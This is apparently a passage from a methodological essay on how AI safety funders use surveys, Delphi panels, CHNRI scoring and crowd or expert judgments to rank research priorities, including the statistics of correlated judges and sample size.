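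A commenter on the published results thought the top score partly reflected how the respondents were chosen and prepared. The commenter said the organisers invited people who already shared a cluster of views, gave them a reading list with memos by some of the cluster's most respected members, then polled them and reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. Several of the memos argued for more work on human takeover, according to the commenter, who guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk.

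The organiser who replied agreed that the agenda gave space to human takeover and that some guests answered after reading the memos. But the organiser said the team had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon sorted them by guests' votes instead. Memos on human takeover did well in those votes, while some of the highlighted memos did not. The organiser also thought many guests had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but lacked complete data to confirm this.

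The reply weakens the charge that the organisers pushed guests towards an answer. It does less to address the complaint about the guest list, because sorting memos by the votes of like-minded people would still bring their shared views to the top. Knowing when guests filled in the survey would help, because if those who answered before the memos appeared also favoured work on human takeover, the reading list could not be the main cause of that preference.

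Another commenter objected less to the invitations than to the description of the respondents as leaders. This commenter named several other schools of thought about existential risk, including academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI development. Each has only a few real leaders, the commenter argued, so averaging the answers from a large gathering mixes their views with those of many other people. The commenter thought a better test of diversity would be whether the summit invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, and expected it to do moderately well on that test. One attendee thought about half of the schools were decently represented.

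The organisers also asked guests in what year there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Guests who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned takeover, while those who gave later years leaned clearly towards fewer. The overall figure of −0.14 does not show this split, and a slightly different mix of guests could have changed its sign.

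### The same people, a different question

Comparing two surveys rarely shows whether the sample or the question caused the difference in results, since both usually change at once. Comparisons within a single survey are more informative. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, four respondents gave stronger controls on access to a model's weights and interfaces 4.75 for importance, which tied for third, but only 2.75 for tractability. As a result, these controls ranked 44th for promise. The respondents were judging what $10 million could do in two years, and this kind of security engineering may need far more money and time. A government able to spend $500 million could reasonably prioritize different items on the list.

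In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms and asked them to tick the ones they expected. They ticked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime most often. But when the same researchers had to write down the one thing that worried them most, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. People will tick a harm they think is real even if they wouldn't name it as their greatest fear.

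The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has attracted attention for its figure of 3% on existential risk, taken as evidence that the field worries about more ordinary things. The survey sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 groups, and 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together, the four groups cover at most 10.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into several groups. That is about the same share as malicious use, the largest single group. A fair comparison would also combine related groups among the other answers, and nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. The answers still support the conclusion that most AI researchers do not have extinction uppermost in their minds, but the 3% figure understates how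 common such worries are.

The figure also doesn't show how likely the respondents thought an existential catastrophe was. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers for asking people to put a probability on AI causing human extinction, because the question left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. But their own question doesn't capture such probabilities. A researcher who believes that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity but sees misinformation doing damage every day might well write "misinformation", and a funder would need to know about both beliefs.

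In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked people who knew each risk to estimate its severity, then asked everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth among concerns. Competition between developers tied for first on severity but was not among the five most common concerns. The two questions differed in both wording and respondents, because experts from every field could answer the second. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside one's own subject may be more memorable, or that the severity scale missed something people care about.

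Saeri and colleagues know that their severity scale affected the ratings of one risk, harm to the welfare of AI systems. The scale's instructions listed ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, all of which concerned people, property or the environment. To rate AI welfare, experts had to use the entry for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. They found this difficult, and several noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The researchers left this risk out of their severity chart and warned against reading its low scores as a judgement that it was unimportant.

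Summit guests could read the question about resources in two ways. Suppose two guests agree that most new money should go to preventing human takeover and a little to misaligned AI. One assumes that the total budget will grow and answers +2 for human takeover and +1 for misaligned AI. The other assumes a fixed budget, where more for one cause means less for another, and answers +1 and −1. Their average score for misaligned AI is zero even though they hold the same view. The commenter who raised the echo objection suspected that this sort of confusion explained the slightly negative result. The gap between the two causes is easier to trust than the score for either, because human takeover scores higher under both readings.

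Some guests' explanations show how much the idea of a margin mattered to their answers. One thought all the causes were extremely important, so answered mainly by how neglected each seemed. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably deal with it. Neither was saying that the causes they marked down were unimportant, and the −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover should not be read that way either.

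The organisers also asked guests to choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Guests most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. O'Brien and colleagues could not have found a similar result because they deliberately left policy off their list. Their survey may help someone choose between technical projects, but it can't show whether the next grant should go to a technical project.

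### Sample or question?

Concentration of power appears in all four surveys, with very different results. At the summit, it had the strongest support for more resources. In the Delphi study, it ranked fourth for severity and was the second most common concern. In London, 3.9% of respondents named control by a few dominant actors as their greatest worry, slightly more than named existential risk. It is missing from O'Brien and colleagues' ranking of research areas because too few respondents rated it.

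It is missing from that ranking because of the sample. O'Brien and colleagues asked about it under the accountability category, but hardly any of their 53 mostly technical respondents chose that category. The London figure is low more because of the question's format, which allowed each person one main worry and spread the answers over 51 groups. Even the most common answer reached only 10.6%.

The agreement between the summit and the Delphi study is some evidence against the echo objection. The Delphi experts came from many more professions than the summit guests, and they finished answering in November 2025, before the summit survey, so the summit's reading list can't have influenced them. Their concern about power suggests that the guests' view wasn't only a product of the meeting. But the two groups were judging somewhat different things, since the Delphi definition covered the unequal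 sharing of AI's benefits, while the summit survey was about a lasting seizure of power. An expert can also consider a risk severe without wanting more people to work on it.

The gap between the London researchers and the summit guests on existential risk is harder to explain. Part of it must come from the sample, because even among the London respondents, about 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. But 5% is still a small share, so surveying only people who thought AGI was inevitable would not have closed the gap. Asking respondents for a single worry probably accounts for much of the rest. The date may matter too, because the London researchers answered some 20 months before the summit guests, and the abilities of the best systems change within months.

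Organisers could test this more cleanly by asking several groups the same questions at the same time. They could also record what each respondent works on, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for future surveys. Organisers could then compare hardware specialists' ratings of hardware security with everyone else's, and see how much of a high score comes from people whose own work would receive the funding.

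## How many judges are needed, and what shared errors do

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the top-ranked area was placed first based on ratings from three people. More raters would have made the result more stable, but how much they would have improved it depends on whether raters' errors are independent or shared. Averaging largely cancels independent errors, so each extra rater helps, but an error that all raters share stays in the average however many there are.

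### Why averaging works

Suppose a problem deserves 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One specialist gives it 30 and another gives it 60. Their average is 45, which is closer to 50 than either rating. If the second specialist had given it 40 instead, that rating would also be 10 points off, but both ratings would be too low, and their average of 35 would be less accurate than the 40 alone.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, explain the difference with an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem. It measures errors as squared distances:

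error of the average = average error of the judges − spread of their answers around the average

Both pairs of specialists have an average squared error of 250. Subtracting the spread of a pair's ratings from 250 gives the squared error of the pair's average rating. The ratings of 30 and 60 have a spread of 225, so their average has a squared error of 25 (5 points, squared). The ratings of 30 and 40 have a spread of only 25, so their average has a squared error of 225 (15 points, squared). Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average rating is never larger than the judges' average squared error. Averaging helps more when the judges' errors fall on opposite sides of the truth.

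### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a similar result for majority votes in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right then rises with n and approaches certainty. The chance is

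P = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n ÷ 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right.

In the earlier worked example, problem A was more important, but the next researcher would do more good on B. If voters choose which problem should get that researcher, B is the right answer. The majority picks B with these probabilities:

| Voters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
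|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The situation in the right-hand column could arise if many voters answered by importance alone. Each would still have a 40% chance of choosing B, but a crowd of 101 would choose A almost every time. The organisers could repeat the vote with another 101 people, get the same answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

The theorem therefore helps a funder only if the voters are more often right than wrong on the question at hand. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) provides some evidence on this from an experiment in which about 200 people with expertise in the same area answered questions with known numerical answers. Their average was close to the truth within their own area, less accurate on general knowledge and entirely inaccurate in another specialist area. But the experiment tested only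 knowledge of established facts, which is different from knowing which of a field's unsolved problems would be more productive to work on.

### Secret votes are not independent votes

Condorcet's other condition, independence, requires more than stopping voters from influencing one another. Organisers can do that by collecting the votes in secret, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the votes will still be correlated if the voters have seen the same evidence, use the same concepts or learned the same methods.

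In a small field like AI safety, shared reading is probably the most obvious cause of shared errors. If a hundred voters each rely on conference papers, they will all underestimate how much work goes into control, even if they read the papers in private.

Shared funders can have a similar effect. If a few grantmakers pay for much of the independent research, the judges will know most about the areas those grantmakers favor, because researchers had the money to publish there. Newcomers who learn the field from the same mentors may also pick up those mentors' views on which problems are hopeless, along with the skills to work on the others.

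Voters who are competent in general can still be wrong together on particular questions. Suppose the available evidence is sound for four questions in five, and each voter is right 65% of the time on those. On the fifth question the evidence misleads everyone, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is therefore right 60% of the time overall, as in the left-hand column of the table, but a majority of 101 such voters is right about 80% of the time rather than 98%. The majority is almost always right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so adding more voters does not help.

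Neglected problems may well be among the misleading questions. Few people write about a problem that few people study, so most judges will have seen little evidence that it matters or that anyone could make progress on it.

### The effective number of judges

For ratings, a short formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance, s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then

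s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With independent judges it would be s² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the n correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 judges and r = 0.2, the effective number of judges is 50 ÷ 10.8, or about 4.6. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, so with r = 0.2 it stays below 5 however many judges there are.

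| Judges | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Ten judges from varied backgrounds, whose errors correlate at r = 0.05, give a more reliable result than 500 judges with r = 0.2, if the individual judges are equally accurate. An organiser who already has 50 similar judges would gain very little from inviting 450 more like them.

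The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. Measuring r for AI safety specialists would require knowing their errors, and therefore the right answers. Agreement among them is a poor substitute, since two judges may give the same rating because both are right. Shared errors distort a ranking only when they favour some problems over others, as when judges all underrate problems that have no literature. If all the judges are too optimistic by the same amount about every problem, the scores are wrong but the order is unaffected.

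### Seeing other people's answers

Judges can also come to share errors during the exercise if they see one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers for two questions, saw the group's average for two, and saw everyone's estimates for two.

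When students saw other answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the group a poorer guide to the truth. The students' confidence also grew more than it did when they answered alone.

By the identity above, if the spread shrinks and the error of the average stays the same, the judges' individual errors must have shrunk. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined whether the group could improve as well. In a dissertation that includes the study, Becker (2018) notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data did find smaller individual errors. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement in the group's median that a standard model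 of social influence predicted.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Most worked in networks of 40. In 13 of these networks everyone was linked to four others, and in another 13 a single person was linked to all the rest. Participants gave one estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to. A control group revised without seeing others' answers.

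In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but this time the groups became more accurate. The error of the group's average fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. Becker and colleagues report that the average improved in 12 of the 13 trials. The control groups showed no significant improvement, so having a second and third try does not explain the result.

This happened because people whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, even after the researchers adjusted for how far each person started from their neighbours. They therefore pulled other people's estimates towards their own more than others pulled theirs away. In networks built around one person, the group's estimate moved towards that person's, and became more or less accurate depending on whether this brought it closer to the truth.

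Other work also suggests that Lorenz and colleagues' result is not general. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier research in which estimates were more accurate with feedback, in the form of statistics or arguments, than without it. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of the network's shape depends on how people's first estimates are distributed.

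A Delphi study is more like the equal networks than the centralised ones, since no one's rating counts for more than another's. A field in which most people read the same few writers is more like the centralised ones. But the equal networks improved because accurate people held to their estimates, and someone estimating candies has some sense of how good their guess is. A specialist who refuses to change a rating of their own research area may know more than the others or may have more at stake, and nobody can check the rating against a known answer to find out which.

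The Zurich data also show that the choice of average can matter more than social influence. The researchers used a figure of 184 inhabitants per square kilometre for Switzerland. The ordinary average of the students' first estimates was 2,644, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of very high ones, was 132. A few extreme answers could distort the ordinary average in the same way in any survey that asks for open-ended quantities, such as how many times more important one problem is than another. The risk is much smaller on a scale from 1 to 5, which limits how extreme an answer can be.

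### The CHNRI method

Health researchers have more experience than anyone in AI safety with pooling specialists' ratings of research ideas. Their most widely used procedure takes its name from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), for which Igor Rudan led its development from 2005. Rudan (2016), in part IV of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, describes how it works:

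1. The organisers define the context, which includes the population, the disease, the region, the number of years in which they expect results, and how much risk the funder will accept.
2. They ask experts to propose research ideas, then merge similar ones and remove duplicates.
3. Each expert scores every idea separately against fixed criteria, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for an informed "not sure". Experts leave a blank where they don't know enough to answer.
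4. The organisers average the answers to give each idea a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, then average across the criteria. Funders or members of the public may give some criteria more weight.

If six experts answer yes, two are unsure, one answers no and one leaves the question blank, the idea gets 7 points from nine answers, or 78%.

The standard criteria are whether researchers can answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reach the people worst off. The first three are mostly about tractability and the other two about importance. None covers how much work is already under way. Users can add such a criterion, and one early exercise on primary health care included one on whether each idea would fill a critical gap in knowledge.

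The method also averages the criteria, whereas the formula for marginal value multiplies them. An idea that scored 100 on four criteria and 0 for preventing disease would get 80 overall, although it would prevent no disease. An AI safety funder who borrowed the method would want to change this step.

Rudan contrasts the CHNRI method with Delphi studies. CHNRI experts submit their scores without discussing them, so neither a forceful participant nor the person running the exercise can sway the rest. Rudan lists independence among the conditions for a useful collective opinion and considers that collecting answers by email meets it. Email meets this condition only in part, because it stops the experts from copying each other but doesn't remove the influence of journals they may all have read or departments where they may all have trained.

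By 2025, researchers had published more than 200 exercises based on the method. The first 50 averaged 48 scorers and 86 ideas, according to Rudan, but the numbers varied widely. In the first national exercise, in South Africa, six experts scored 63 ideas. Five influential World Health Organization exercises on the main causes of child death used between 13 and 45 scorers each.

### How many scorers make a stable ranking

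Reviewers of CHNRI papers often asked whether another group of experts would have produced a different list. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in part VI of the same series, examined this question using data from a newborn health exercise in which 91 people had scored 205 ideas. For each of a range of panel sizes from 15 to 90, they drew 1,000 random panels from the 91 scorers, with replacement, so the same person could appear more than once in a panel. They then ranked the ideas using each panel's scores and compared the result with the ranking from all 91 scorers.

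| Scorers in the resampled panel | Ideas shared with the full group's top 20 (median) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Random scoring would have produced an overlap of about two ideas in the top 20. The order of all 205 ideas took fewer scorers to stabilize than the top 20 did. With 45 scorers, the median rank correlation with the full group's order reached 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that 45 to 55 experts are enough for highly reproducible priorities.

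A funder might be less satisfied, because with 55 scorers, five of the 20 ideas on the list typically differed from the full group's choice. A high correlation across 205 ideas can hide this, because a panel can achieve one by telling good ideas from poor ones, while a funder who can pay for 20 cares most about the close calls near the cut-off. Yoshida and colleagues also acknowledge that their threshold for stability, 15 out of 20, was arbitrary.

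The number of scorers needed also depends on how far apart the ideas are. CHNRI scores typically range from just above 90 to below 20, so many pairs of ideas are easy to separate. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues were nearly tied, and 55 experts would be very unlikely to produce a repeatable ranking of them. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues had 53 respondents, but each rated only part of the list, so the figure of 45 to 55 scorers does not show that its sample was large enough.

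Rudan's 2025 review says that an independent group recently replicated the finding, but the study it cites supports it only partly. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, resampled three large surveys about how to report clinical trials and what to measure in burn care, and counted how many items kept the same median rating as in the full survey. On average, 60 participants reproduced 81% of the medians, but one of the surveys needed 80 participants to reach 80%. Manyara and colleagues put the equivalent figure for the CHNRI study at 85 scorers. Both studies found diminishing gains from adding judges, but they do not agree on how many are needed.

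### What resampling leaves out

Yoshida and colleagues state that no gold standard exists for judging whether the experts' opinion was accurate. Their study tests reliability, but only in a limited way, because every resampled panel is drawn from the same 91 people. An idea that all 91 underrated will rank low in every panel.

In the earlier example of 50 judges with r = 0.2, a fifth of the variance in each judge's error comes from something they all share, and the rest is personal. Resampling detects only the personal part, so it would put the typical error of the group's average at 0.13 times that of a single judge, when the real figure is 0.46. Quadrupling the panel to 200 would halve the apparent error to 0.06 but reduce the real one only to 0.45.

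Recruiting a second panel would be a stronger test, particularly if different organisers chose whom to invite. It would show how much the ranking depended on who was originally invited and who chose to reply, which resampling cannot vary. Yoshida and colleagues note that they could not tell how non-response and self-selection had affected their results. Two new panels would probably also agree with each other less than the resampled panels agreed with the full group, because the resampled panels were drawn from that group.

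Yoshida and colleagues compared subgroups of the newborn exercise's original panel, though nobody recruited a second panel. The 61 researchers and the 30 other members, who included policymakers, programme managers and health practitioners, shared 10 of their top 20 ideas and agreed completely on the first three. Scorers in high-income countries and those in low- or middle-income countries shared only eight of their top 20, although both groups put the same idea first.

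Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, since smaller groups give less stable rankings. Yoshida and colleagues thought that real differences of opinion also contributed, especially between richer and poorer countries. An organiser could therefore recruit 55 people, all from rich countries, and get a stable ranking that still missed more than half of the ideas that colleagues elsewhere would put in the top 20. An AI safety exercise would run the same risk if all its scorers came from one city, one school of thought or a few companies.

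Scorers from the two groups of countries also used the scale differently. Across all the ideas, the median score for how much disease an idea could prevent was 54 among scorers from poorer countries and 32 among those from richer ones. This does no harm if everyone scores every idea. But CHNRI scorers may leave blanks when they don't feel able to judge an idea, so an idea scored mostly by generous scorers would get an unfair advantage.

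### Later checks on CHNRI rankings

Organisers of recent exercises have tried to detect such divisions. Rudan reports that Peige Song and Yajie Zhu added confidence intervals to the scores, introduced a better measure of how much experts agree on each idea, and searched for clusters of experts who score alike. Clustering can show that 50 scorers are really a few blocs, but it can't detect an error that every bloc shares. The confidence intervals, which come from resampling, don't reflect that error either.

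Rudan also describes an exercise on preparing for pandemics that compared the experts' priorities with ChatGPT's and found strong similarities. Rudan expects agreement between people and AI systems to strengthen confidence in a ranking. Such agreement would be better support if the two had separate sources of information, but Rudan describes ChatGPT as trained on human collective knowledge. If the experts underrate a problem because little has been written about it, a model trained on the same literature may well underrate it too.

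Gupta and colleagues at the World Health Organization came closest to checking priorities against later events, in a study that Rudan summarises. They took 20 research priorities for newborn health that their own department had identified in 2014 and looked for relevant studies, trials and funding up to May 2022. They judged that researchers had taken up eight of the priorities to a high degree, 11 to a moderate degree and one to a low degree.

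This shows that researchers pursued ideas on the list, but not that the list caused them to. Experts asked for the most promising ideas in their field are likely to name some that they or their colleagues already plan to pursue. Rudan accepts that a proper evaluation would need a comparison with what would have happened without the exercise. Even if the list did redirect researchers, high uptake wouldn't show that the experts had chosen well.

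## How crowds and experts compare when ranking research

Judging whether crowds or experts rank research better requires knowing which research turned out best. Researchers usually have to use a substitute, such as experts' opinions of the crowd's ideas, patients' preferences, or citation counts. Most studies comparing the two come from medicine, where the crowd consists of lay people. Crowds in AI safety are mostly specialists and forum readers, so the results apply only partly to them.

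### Proposing research questions

An open call for ideas might reveal problems that a vote on a fixed list would miss. Beck, Brasseur and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing research questions in science*, studied two such calls by the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a European research institution that wanted ideas from outside the scientific profession. The first, on mental illness, produced 746 usable questions from 155 people, about half of them medical practitioners such as nurses and therapists. The second, on accidental injuries, produced 147 questions, mostly from patients and their relatives.

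For comparison, Beck and colleagues took 99 questions on mental illness and 83 on injuries from papers in scientific conference proceedings. One senior scientist scored the mental illness questions from 1 to 5, and four scored the injury questions on the same scale. None of them knew who had written the questions.

| Crowd questions compared with scientists' questions | Novelty | Scientific impact | Practical impact |
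|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness: one random question per person | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
| Mental illness: each person's best question | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Injuries: all questions | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Injuries: best fifth of questions | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher |

The crowd did better only after the researchers used the scientists' own scores to exclude its weaker questions. Anyone who submits ten ordinary questions will probably have one that is better than the average conference question. In the mental illness project, people who submitted many questions did not write better ones on average, but their best question was better. The crowd's advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for the number of questions.

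The conference questions had also been selected, since the researchers who wrote them and the conference reviewers had thought them worth presenting. But different people made that selection, whereas the scientist's accidental overestimates helped decide which crowd questions entered the comparison. A funder who wanted the crowd's best ideas would still need someone able to recognise them among hundreds. The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft made its own selection and eventually funded three research groups to work on questions from the two calls.

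In both projects, about 59% of the crowd's questions restated a problem without suggesting a cause or a solution, such as "How can you help people with hoarding disorder?" Funders may learn from such questions what troubles people, but researchers get little to start from. About half of the questions linked the subject to another field, often one outside medicine, and these links may help with problems that no single discipline covers.

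Nurses and patients can contribute because they have direct experience of illness. Their nearest counterparts in AI safety are probably people who run AI agents at work or deal with security incidents. They could report failures that researchers have overlooked, but nobody has experience with AI systems far more capable than today's. Beck and colleagues were unsure whether their results would hold in fields further from everyday life, such as quantum physics.

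### Judging proposals

Henry Sauermann, Chiara Franzoni and Diletta Di Marco asked more than 2,300 members of the public to judge proposals that researchers had already written. *When Citizens Judge Science*, an early version of the study, describes how they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of four proposals that were raising money on a crowdfunding site. The proposals concerned drugs for COVID-19, a possible bacterial trigger for Alzheimer's disease, conflict between people and otters in Florida, and the economic preferences of people of different sexual orientations.

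Participants scored the project's social impact, its scientific merit and the abilities of its team. They then said how strongly they would recommend it for funding, and chose whether to keep a bonus of up to $1 or donate it to the project. When the final version came out in 2025, the universities announced through idw, a science news service, that participants had given social impact and scientific merit nearly equal weight and the team's qualifications less.

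Income and education made no clear difference to recommendations but did affect donations. Among people with less income and education, 14.2% strongly recommended a project and then kept the money, compared with 7.2% of people with more. A fund that let AI safety donors choose where their own money went would therefore give more weight to the views of people who can afford to donate, even if everyone shared the same priorities. Letting people vote on how to divide a common fund would avoid that problem, but the result would still depend on who chose to vote.

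People with a personal link to the subject, such as those who knew someone with Alzheimer's disease, were more likely to recommend the project and to donate. It is less certain that they exaggerated its benefits to society. *How public judgment is redirecting research priorities* (2025), a summary from Sauermann's university, ESMT Berlin, attributes part of their support to such exaggeration. The early version found no significant difference in impact ratings between people with and without a personal link, so this result may depend on the method of analysis.

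When the researchers asked participants to explain their impact ratings, about 75% of the answers concerned the importance of the problem, 19% concerned scientific merit, and about 1% mentioned the team. Participants also supported projects that they thought would have a large impact even when they doubted the science or the team. They judged impact mostly by importance and gave little thought to tractability. An AI safety poll that asked lay people which projects would "do the most good" would probably favour frightening problems in the same way, even if they were less tractable.

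No experts scored the same four proposals, so the study can't show whether experts would have chosen better. It does suggest a limited role for the public. People with no scientific training can say how much they care about different kinds of harm, and scientists have no special authority on that question. In AI safety, a similar question is how much weight to give a small chance of extinction relative to harm that is happening now.

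### Ranking topics

Lay people with and without direct experience of a problem may rank research topics in nearly the same order. Bartek, Truitt and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Crowdsourcing in Research Prioritization*, asked 350 people with back pain and 397 without it to choose their top five from 18 research topics. The groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.88 and shared nine of their top ten topics. People with back pain ranked self-care first, while the others ranked the causes of back pain first.

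The groups may have agreed partly because many people in the second group had also had low back pain. About 80% of people have it at some time, and the questionnaire that divided the groups asked only about current symptoms. The list of topics also came from doctors and researchers, which limited how far the groups could differ. The groups differed more when participants could suggest extra topics. People with back pain wrote comments about twice as long, and only 5% of their comments contained nothing useful, compared with 17% in the other group.

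Scientists took part in a similar exercise on breast cancer. In *Breast cancer research gaps*, Wilson, Boundouki and colleagues (2024) asked 510 people in Britain to rank 22 themes by priority, then compared each group's ranking with the patients'.

| Group | Number of people | Correlation with patients' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 162 | 0.84 |
| Clinicians | 122 | 0.75 |
| Scientists | 43 | 0.65 |

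Patients, clinicians and the public all ranked better prevention first or second, while scientists ranked it sixth. Scientists' top priority was the ability to predict which treatments will work for which patients. They also gave better laboratory models for testing treatments a higher priority than patients did. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because an average from 43 people is less precise than one from 162, and random error lowers a correlation.

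Agreement with patients measures whether a ranking reflects their wishes, not whether it is valid. Scientists may have wanted better laboratory models to speed up the search for every new treatment or to get money for their own equipment, and their ranking would look the same either way.

In a trial run, Wilson and colleagues asked 20 members of the public to score each theme separately out of 10. Every average fell between 8.9 and 9.7, which barely separated the themes, so the team switched to asking people for a full ranking. Organisers of AI safety surveys can expect the same difficulty if they ask people to rate alarming problems one at a time.

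### Do experts predict results?

Experts ought to have an advantage in judging whether a project will succeed. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) tests this using records supplied by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research. It analyses 16,636 scores that the foundation's committee members gave to 5,769 proposals before meeting to discuss them.

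The team used a language model to estimate how well each reviewer knew a proposal's subject, by comparing the proposal's text with the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's own papers. They treated the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. The same endocrinologist could therefore count as an expert on a proposal about treating pre-diabetes but not on one about brain disorders. For funded projects, the team then collected data on publications, citations and public attention, such as press coverage, over at least five years.

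Only the experts' scores clearly predicted how many publications and citations a project would produce. Projects that an expert scored one step worse on a five-step scale typically produced 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. The other reviewers' scores were not significantly linked to either outcome. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* predicted outcomes no better than those who had not.

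But the experts made larger errors on average than the other reviewers. They were more accurate when they gave low scores and less accurate when they gave the highest ones, because many of the projects they praised did worse than they expected. Reviewers can make better predictions despite larger errors. For example, a reviewer who scores every project one step too high still ranks them correctly, while one who gives every project a 3 out of 5 is never off by more than two steps but doesn't help the funder choose.

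The reason experts overrated projects in their own domain is unknown. They may have overestimated the importance of the results, favoured proposals that confirmed their expectations, or deliberately tried to direct money to their field. Franzoni and colleagues doubt that fondness for the subject explains it, since that should have raised the low scores too. They also found no general preference for novel proposals in a subsample, which suggests the failures were not simply risky bets. They warn that adding experts may not correct the error, and may make it worse, because the experts are likely to share it.

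Two features of the data make the results less certain. Foundation staff chose the reviewers, and mainstream proposals may have been easier to predict and more likely to be assigned to an expert. The foundation also funded only about 17% of proposals, so nobody can observe what the others would have achieved. Franzoni and colleagues used a statistical correction for this, but the evidence that experts' low scores were accurate comes from projects the foundation funded despite those scores.

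In a 2016 paper, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues described an experiment in which they assigned medical research proposals to reviewers at random, so that the choice of reviewer would not bias the results. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. They also marked down highly novel proposals. This penalty would be especially damaging in a search for neglected problems, since few reviewers will have seen earlier work on them.

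Studies also disagree about what close knowledge helps reviewers to recognise. Franzoni and colleagues describe Danielle Li's finding that panels at the US National Institutes of Health were better at identifying strong proposals, but no better at identifying weak ones, when their permanent members knew the applicant's work. The Danish experts, by contrast, were most accurate about the proposals they disliked. A funder can reasonably expect specialists to know more than outsiders, but it can't assume that their errors will always favour their own field, so it can't correct for a fixed amount of bias.

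### Letting applicants judge one another

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies for a grant also reviews other applications in the same round. These reviewers know research well, so the method resembles a vote among AI safety researchers more closely than a public poll does. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, has tested the method since 2024 in a programme for the humanities and cultural studies while keeping its usual panel, according to its *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*.

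Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as Reviewers*. The foundation received 140 proposals, and 323 applicants each reviewed four or five of them. The applicants' scores produced a list of ten proposals to fund, and the panel of eight recommended eleven. Three proposals appeared on both lists. Random selection would have produced about 0.8 shared proposals on average, so the two groups agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. The foundation funded all 18 proposals on the two lists.

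Some of the difference arose before the panel had read anything. Stafford (2025), who worked on the evaluation, explained in a talk that foundation staff had first cut the 140 proposals to 70. The applicants' favourites included some that the staff had already dropped. The applicants also worked for 1,763 hours, compared with about 280 for the panel and staff.

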